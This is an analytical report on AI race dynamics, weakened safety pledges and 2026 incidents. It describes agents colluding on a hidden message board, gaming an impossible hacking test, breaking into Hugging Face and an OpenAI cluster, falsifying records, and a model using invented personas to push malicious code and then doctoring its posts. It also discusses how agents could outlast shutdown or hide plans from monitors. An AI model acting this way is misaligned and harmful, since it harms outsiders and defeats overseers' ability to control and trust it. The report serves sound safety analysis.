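In September 2026 OpenAI said that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, not only before launch, which could give testers far more time. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. A fixed minimum testing period would leave less to the company's discretion. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests requiring developers to test each new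 version of a powerful model for at least ten days before using it internally for anything else, and says the minimum might later rise to 90. By comparison, some of OpenAI's testers got less than a week, according to City AM.

Staffing is harder to follow from outside. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many technical staff worked in each of their safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams but gave no numbers, while the Chinese company Z.ai said its safety centre had more than ten. The graders saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Without numbers over several years, outsiders can't tell whether competition has drawn people away from safety work or safety teams have grown more slowly than their companies.

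### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are supposed to protect precautions from competitive pressure, because companies write them in advance. Several frameworks once included a promise to pause if models approached certain danger thresholds. By June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such promises.

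Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One of the institute's reviewers said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and thought that Meta had backslid as well. The reviewers feared a race to the bottom, in which each company uses its competitors' laxity to justify its own.

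These clauses are the clearest evidence that rivalry affects safety rules, because the companies wrote the connection down. But the clauses aren't necessarily reckless. In some of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, firms keep to a safe pace because each would race if the other did, and a written clause could serve as that threat. The threat works only if the firm starts out at the safe pace and its rivals know what would make it race. Few of the frameworks' thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has reached one. The clauses' condition may also be too easy to meet. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework, so a developer that counted them as competitors could immediately claim that others weren't taking similar precautions.

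Another problem with a promise to consider pausing if rivals pause is that it doesn't require anyone to pause first. If every developer makes this promise, they can all continue racing without breaking it.

Some frameworks also leave it unclear who can enforce them. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision. An executive worried about a competitor may therefore be able to release a model without changing the framework.

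The institute's July 2026 index is the latest independent grading of nine companies. Seven reviewers graded them from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of those areas.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
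| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

The companies usually thought to be leading the race got the best grades. That fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which a team that knows it is behind cuts safety to catch up. But the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and rich companies can afford to publish more, which would explain the pattern equally well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and those four received the four lowest scores.

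The graders aren't a random sample of experts either. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. These are good reasons to doubt fine distinctions, such as the one between a C and a C+. They matter less for the finding about pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks.

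### Normal accidents and the normalisation of deviance

Competition might make an accident more likely without anyone deciding to take a big risk. Two sociologists developed well-known theories of how that happens in organisations, though neither was writing about AI.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that small faults can combine in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't understand in time. The other is tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another too quickly or rigidly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, because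 they add parts that can interact in new ways.

A possible AI case is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

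The case fits the first half of Perrow's theory fairly well. Testing a capable model means containing something that can search for weaknesses in computer systems, including its own enclosure, whereas a faulty valve in a power plant doesn't search for a way around the backup valve. The fit with tight coupling is weaker, because the companies could stop testing, while a reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. But the pause came only after the models had reached real systems.

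Two such incidents so close together suggest that the problem wasn't limited to one company. But both companies may have monitored their tests too loosely, which would be an ordinary fault with a standard fix. If so, the new guardrails should make escapes rarer, but if Perrow's theory applies, escapes should continue by routes that the guardrails' designers didn't anticipate, and some may even involve the guardrails themselves.

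Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) presents a theory of how people get used to warning signs. Its subject is the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, until they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed the rules, and the pressure to keep to a launch schedule shaped what seemed reasonable to them.

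OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, which the institute's survey defines as normal use by many teams. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that AI companies had often not put safeguards on their internal models. Every month of internal use without a disaster could make late testing look safer than it is, just as every safe landing made the damaged seals look safer than they were.

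But Vaughan's theory needs a standard from which people gradually depart, and it isn't clear that OpenAI ever required outside tests before internal use, so its practice may reflect a missing rule rather than drift from an existing one. OpenAI is also still aware of the danger. It told the institute that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, and that another model monitors the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents. Awareness alone doesn't rule out Vaughan's explanation, since the shuttle engineers also knew about the seals and wrote reports on them. It would be a better sign if outside tests finished before broad internal use began. The institute has recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

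Companies weakened their pause promises deliberately and in public, and some cited their competitors as a reason. This doesn't fit Vaughan's theory, and the race models explain it better than any theory of gradual drift does.

### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew so much attention partly because a senior colleague backed him. Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such powerful systems.

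Coxon said that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). In Tan's model, such a belief is another reason to hurry, whether or not it is true.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic sincerely fear extinction, but in saying that the company was trying its best, he did not concede that it was acting irresponsibly. People who have read his reply as complete agreement go a little too far.

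Two days before the resignation, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him alongside a sceptic, the New York legislator Alex Bores, who observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

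Coxon and Hubinger probably meant what they said, though some sceptics think that talk of extinction is a way of advertising how powerful a product is. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had little obvious reason to promote the industry because he was leaving it altogether. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is also an odd thing to say about an employer that is preparing to sell shares to the public.

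Employees can be sincere about AI risk without being good at forecasting it. Hubinger's 10% estimate can't be calculated from past AI extinctions because there haven't been any, and his work on alignment doesn't supply the missing data. Employees are much better placed to describe what they see at work, such as whose projects get staff, whose warnings managers heed and what people celebrate, so their testimony on these subjects is the most useful for judging whether competition affects safety.

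Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected video statements from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said that laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, described constant reorganisations in some laboratories and said that OpenAI was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left the same year after disagreeing with its leaders over safety strategy, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

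These accounts agree, but an organisation that worries about AI chose whom to film, and employees who are content with their company seldom make videos saying so. There is also a bias in the other direction. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If few people from Meta or xAI speak out, that may be more because speaking out is risky than because conditions there are good.

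Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees with Coxon's colleagues about how free the companies are to slow down. He told Reuters that they were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and that anyone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. His objection makes it harder to apply the race models to actual companies, because in those models a firm that slows down alone loses a lot and makes the world little safer. If Irving is right, companies have more room to slow down than they admit, and blaming their rivals is partly an excuse.

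### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* quantifies the danger from competition. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their own answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

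For each of 24 risks over the following five years, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democracy around the world. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

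Assuming nothing changed, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5 on average. This was level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, at the top of the list. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), or 7% if pragmatic efforts were made.

The interval measures only the uncertainty in the panel's average, which could still be wrong. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Experts in general also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths rather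 than one million.

Besides rivalry between companies, the category includes states competing for strategic advantage, and a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe. The 16.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a race between OpenAI and Anthropic kills a million people.

When the experts were asked to assume that companies and governments would make the effort to reduce the risks, their estimate of the risk from competition fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. Their estimate of the risk from dangerous capabilities fell by a little over two fifths, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may have thought competition unusually easy to manage, but each participant in a race has a reason not to make the effort they were asked to assume. The 7% therefore suggests how low the risk might be if the participants cooperated, but it isn't evidence that they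 will.

When the experts were asked to pick the three risks that worried them most, competition wasn't among the five risks chosen most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Perhaps many of the experts see competition as something that makes other dangers worse, and so named those dangers instead.

### When competition rewards caution

AI developers haven't always released a model as soon as it worked, even when competing for customers. Curi and colleagues recount that Axios reported on August 7, 2026 on a delay to OpenAI's Astra over cybersecurity risks, and that the company released the model on September 3. On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back a still more powerful model, in a month when it and Anthropic had both launched new models to win customers. That timing suggests OpenAI cared about more than beating its rival.

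These delays count against the cruder versions of the race argument, but better models of the race are consistent with them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable margin can be safe and still win. A company that already has a strong product on sale also loses less by delaying the next one. And a company can still use a model that it holds back from customers. Curi and colleagues report, for example, that in early September OpenAI credited a stronger, unreleased model with proving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Delaying the release protected the public from misuse of the product but didn't remove any danger from using the model inside the company.

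Another sign of restraint is that companies have limited access to some models. The Future of Life Institute reports that some models in early 2026 crossed thresholds that the companies thought too serious for an unrestricted release. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write a working attack for as little as $50 a run.

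In other cases the caution came from the government. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed, and released it to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). These cases show that a company can survive a delay in the middle of a race, but not that it would have chosen to delay on its own.

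Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. That it gave up revenue is good evidence that competition doesn't determine everything a developer does. But the decision was about how a customer would use a finished model, and Anthropic could be strict about that while still hurrying its research.

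Customers are the most plausible commercial reason for caution, since a business that depends on an AI model wants it to be reliable. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, distinguishes product accidents from non-product accidents. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, that is a product accident, and the customer can sue or switch to a competitor. If a model escapes during training and damages a stranger's computers, no customer has been let down, so the market hardly punishes the developer. Trout concludes that market forces add to the pressure from legal liability for product accidents and small risks, but put too little pressure on developers to prevent non-product catastrophes.

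Trout's argument implies that companies will take the most care just before a model reaches customers, and less while only their own staff are using it. The argument is theoretical and favours the insurance business, but this prediction fits what OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's outside testers finished before the public got the model, but after much of the company had started using it.

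Developers also have a reputation to protect, and Anthropic has built much of its business on being the safety-minded company. Trout points out that this incentive is limited, because an AI disaster as notorious as Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. The developer at fault would bear only part of that loss, and other developers, however careful, could do little to avoid their share.

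## Harm caused while systems are trained and tested

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI closely resembled Trout's example of an escaped model, though it happened during a test rather than training. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the British government's AI testers had also reported unauthorised actions by models in tests. These incidents are the best evidence that AI research can harm outsiders directly. The people whose systems the models attacked had no say in how carefully the experiments were run.

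### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test has 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser. In each task, the agent must use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

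The researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a server inside the company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and gave some enough computing time to run for days. Most of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

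Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave notes for one another on the software server. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days.

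Within hours the agents knew how to produce the flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were after the test's solutions. METR's account is better supported because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

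The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some private data. They also got into accounts at a few other services using login details that people had left exposed online. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

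*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses how late OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July. California later sued the company over the attack.

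Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the breach. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software server. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, so OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The people in charge of the response didn't understand why the message board mattered. Resuming two days after the shutdown looks hurried, but a laboratory with no rivals might have done the same.

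Afterwards OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and restricted access to the research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Tan's formula allows for this kind of response to a warning shot.

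### A British test and an Australian portal

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses for hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the developers' hacking filters switched off. Staff didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task.

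In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

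The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and published an account on 4 August. AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it now checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Its staff also searched about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough, which is close to the drift Vaughan described at NASA.

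Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company blames a misconfiguration of the environment, which was run by a third party. The models' instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had access from the start, so no model needed to break out.

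In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test, when it reportedly got past repeated blocks and entered closed parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, dates the incident to 18 June 2026. The agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Nobody is known to have lost personal Medicare information. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until September, at least ten weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

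The Medicare breach did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more troubling in one way. OpenAI's hacking test rewarded agents for breaking into systems. The agent in the Medicare breach was looking up health spending, so it had no such reason to break in, and the block on the website was a clear enough sign to stay out.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). (AISI coincidentally also counted 19 actions.) The clustering might mean that one generation of models behaved unusually badly, or it might reflect where OpenAI looked, since the company reviewed millions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

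### The model or the experiment?

Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, told AAP that the British case suggested Anthropic had less control over its models than it thought. On this view, the fault lay in the models' behaviour, because a well-aligned agent wouldn't attack strangers even if its testers supervised it loosely. On the other view, the fault lay with the people who gave capable hacking agents an open or badly guarded route to the internet, switched off their safeguards and failed to watch them. AISI accepts part of this, saying that its own design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. The developers accept both explanations. OpenAI called its breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and Anthropic said much the same about the British case, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release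 Testing*.

Both are probably to blame, but it's unclear how much each contributed. One way to find out is to run the same experiment with different models. AISI came close to doing this, and its figures can be broken down by model.

| Model in AISI's test | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

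The shares differ between models, so the choice of model mattered, not only the experiment. But the nine Mythos runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. And 44 runs are too few to show that the five other models were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of them may also have been less capable hackers, in which case their clean record is weak evidence of their alignment.

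After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. The same model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's ordinary products. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Even so, a difference that large is strong evidence that the researchers' choices mattered too.

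Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start an attack might still not be enough for tests this big. Suppose 30,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting something like the Hugging Face attack. At least one will almost certainly do so. Cutting each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000 still leaves a 26% chance that at least one will. One agent can be enough, because others may follow. METR found that 533 agents were already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

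What the agents believed also matters. An agent that thinks it is playing a game with invented opponents may behave well towards real people, in which case the testers who confused it would be mostly to blame. AISI said in August that it couldn't be sure when its agent understood that its actions were real. Its researchers replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

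That result is strong evidence against the idea that the model was merely confused. OpenAI's transcripts are further evidence against it. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and outside their task, but joined anyway. One hesitated over running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, so the models were able to refuse.

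Newer models seem to behave better. eWeek reported that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. But AISI found that newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising a test rather than from better values, and researchers can't tell which from simulations alone.

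#### How the models learned to misbehave

Research practice did much to shape the models' behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model, it found that agents had often faced tasks that were broken or missing a file. Some got round the problem by probing parts of the system they weren't meant to touch, and training rewarded them for succeeding. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

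So even if the model was at fault, OpenAI's training probably helped create the fault. Both the training and the test gave agents impossible tasks and scored them on results, and the agents responded in much the same way. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (about 22%), but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks can't fully explain the British test, where some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

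A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model, one in the usual way and one only on tasks that people had checked, with penalties for cheating. Researchers could then give both the same test, with and without the ordinary safeguards. If the carefully trained copy behaved well even without safeguards, the training would be the main thing to fix. If both misbehaved, the problem would be more basic to the technology, and laboratories would have to depend on containment. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, but it is changing its security, monitoring and training all at once, so researchers won't be able to tell from its next results which change made a difference.

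Until someone runs such an experiment, we can still ask which risky conditions the tests needed. Researchers can't measure a model's full hacking ability while a filter blocks its attacks, so switching off the filters was hard to avoid. The tests could more easily have done without open internet access, and AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. Monitoring the agents live would barely have affected the results, yet OpenAI didn't run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test live. The lack of monitoring is the clearest failure of practice in either case, because the experimenters gained so little from it.

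### Incidents that outsiders hear about

These cases can't show how often AI experiments go wrong, because agents that behaved less conspicuously could well have gone unnoticed in both. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. If the agents had chosen a target that monitored its systems less closely, the public might have learned of the intrusion much later or not at all. AISI's agent happened to use a network for disguising internet traffic, which set off a general security alarm.

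Most published cases come from organisations that looked for incidents and were willing to report them. A developer that reports nothing may have safer models, poor monitoring or legal concerns about disclosure. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But the worst incidents get the most attention, and the overwhelming majority of AISI's runs went as intended. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need to know how many agents each company runs, under what conditions, and how thoroughly it checks them. OpenAI had METR omit some of these figures from its report to protect commercial secrets.

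METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. Its own investigation at OpenAI had serious limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators would cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it disclosed every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Under the agreement, METR couldn't address how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training, which are the two questions that matter most for deciding whether the model or the research practice was responsible. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged being aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

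The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own three incidents. It agreed to an initial eight-week investigation in which METR would have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic would also allow the employees to share confidential information. These terms are much closer to what an investigator would need to judge whether a company's research practice was at fault.

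### What would turn an incident into a catastrophe

None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was mostly stolen data and the cost of cleaning up. Nevertheless, one of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one people would get. Whether that is right depends on how much more would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

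The most obvious difference would be the target. Forlini suggests a bank or a hospital, where the same skills could ruin or kill people. An attack on one hospital would be a tragedy, but far smaller than a catastrophe. To damage a whole society, agents would probably have to strike many essential systems at once or give someone the means to cause mass deaths, and they would have to keep going after people noticed.

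The agents at OpenAI couldn't do that. They ran on the company's own computers, and the attack weakened sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at once for reasons METR couldn't establish. To survive a shutdown, they would have had to copy a model's weights to machines that OpenAI didn't control and that had enough computing power to run it. Their control of an OpenAI research cluster a week later is more worrying in this respect than anything they did to Hugging Face, because a developer that loses control of its own machines may also lose the ability to turn its models off.

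Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily undo its work, either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. AISI's agents reused old accounts in the same way. A series of agents that each run only briefly can therefore achieve something that none of them could finish alone.

More dangerous agents would also have to hide from people. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts. But all the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, with little interest in deceiving human reviewers. They wrote out their plans openly in their reasoning, and a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch. OpenAI says that its current monitors would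 have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it has improved those monitors since the attack, knowing what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something new.

An agent can cause a disaster without trying to. It needs only a task for which something disastrous is a useful step, and scruples weak enough to let it take that step. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and at least one of their leaders seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it looked useless for that purpose. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done anything worse, so the strength of their remaining scruples is unknown.

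Finally, the people and systems the agents encounter would have to fail to stop them. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and one maintainer refused a piece of suspicious code. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

These conditions aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the risk that an agent meets them all. If an agent had a 10% chance of meeting each of four conditions, multiplying would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting all four. But a model that is better at breaking into systems is probably also better at copying itself and covering its tracks, so one jump in ability could make several conditions easier to meet at once.

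## AI systems that do AI research, and the pace of progress

How soon such a jump comes increasingly depends on AI itself. Frontier developers use their models to write most of their code and run many of their experiments, so each model helps build the next. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that a machine that outdid people at intellectual work could design an even better machine, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

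In June 2026 Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement, which The Decoder describes as an AI system designing its own successor without human help, had not happened yet. A weaker version, in which models do much of the work and people direct it, is already normal at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers expect this automation to lead to rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

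### How a model helps to build its successor

AI research follows a loop. Someone proposes a change, perhaps to the training data or to how training rewards good answers, then writes the code and tests it on a small model. If the result is better, they try the change on a larger model. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese survey of work on self-improving AI, found much the same loop in every approach it examined.

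AI has changed coding more than any other step in AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

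Models can also speed up the experiments themselves. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a prompt that was fairly vague, according to The Decoder. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data, when developers shape its skills and behaviour. The start-up Weco had one agent rewrite another agent's code for eight days, and says the result beat a version that its engineers had spent two years tuning.

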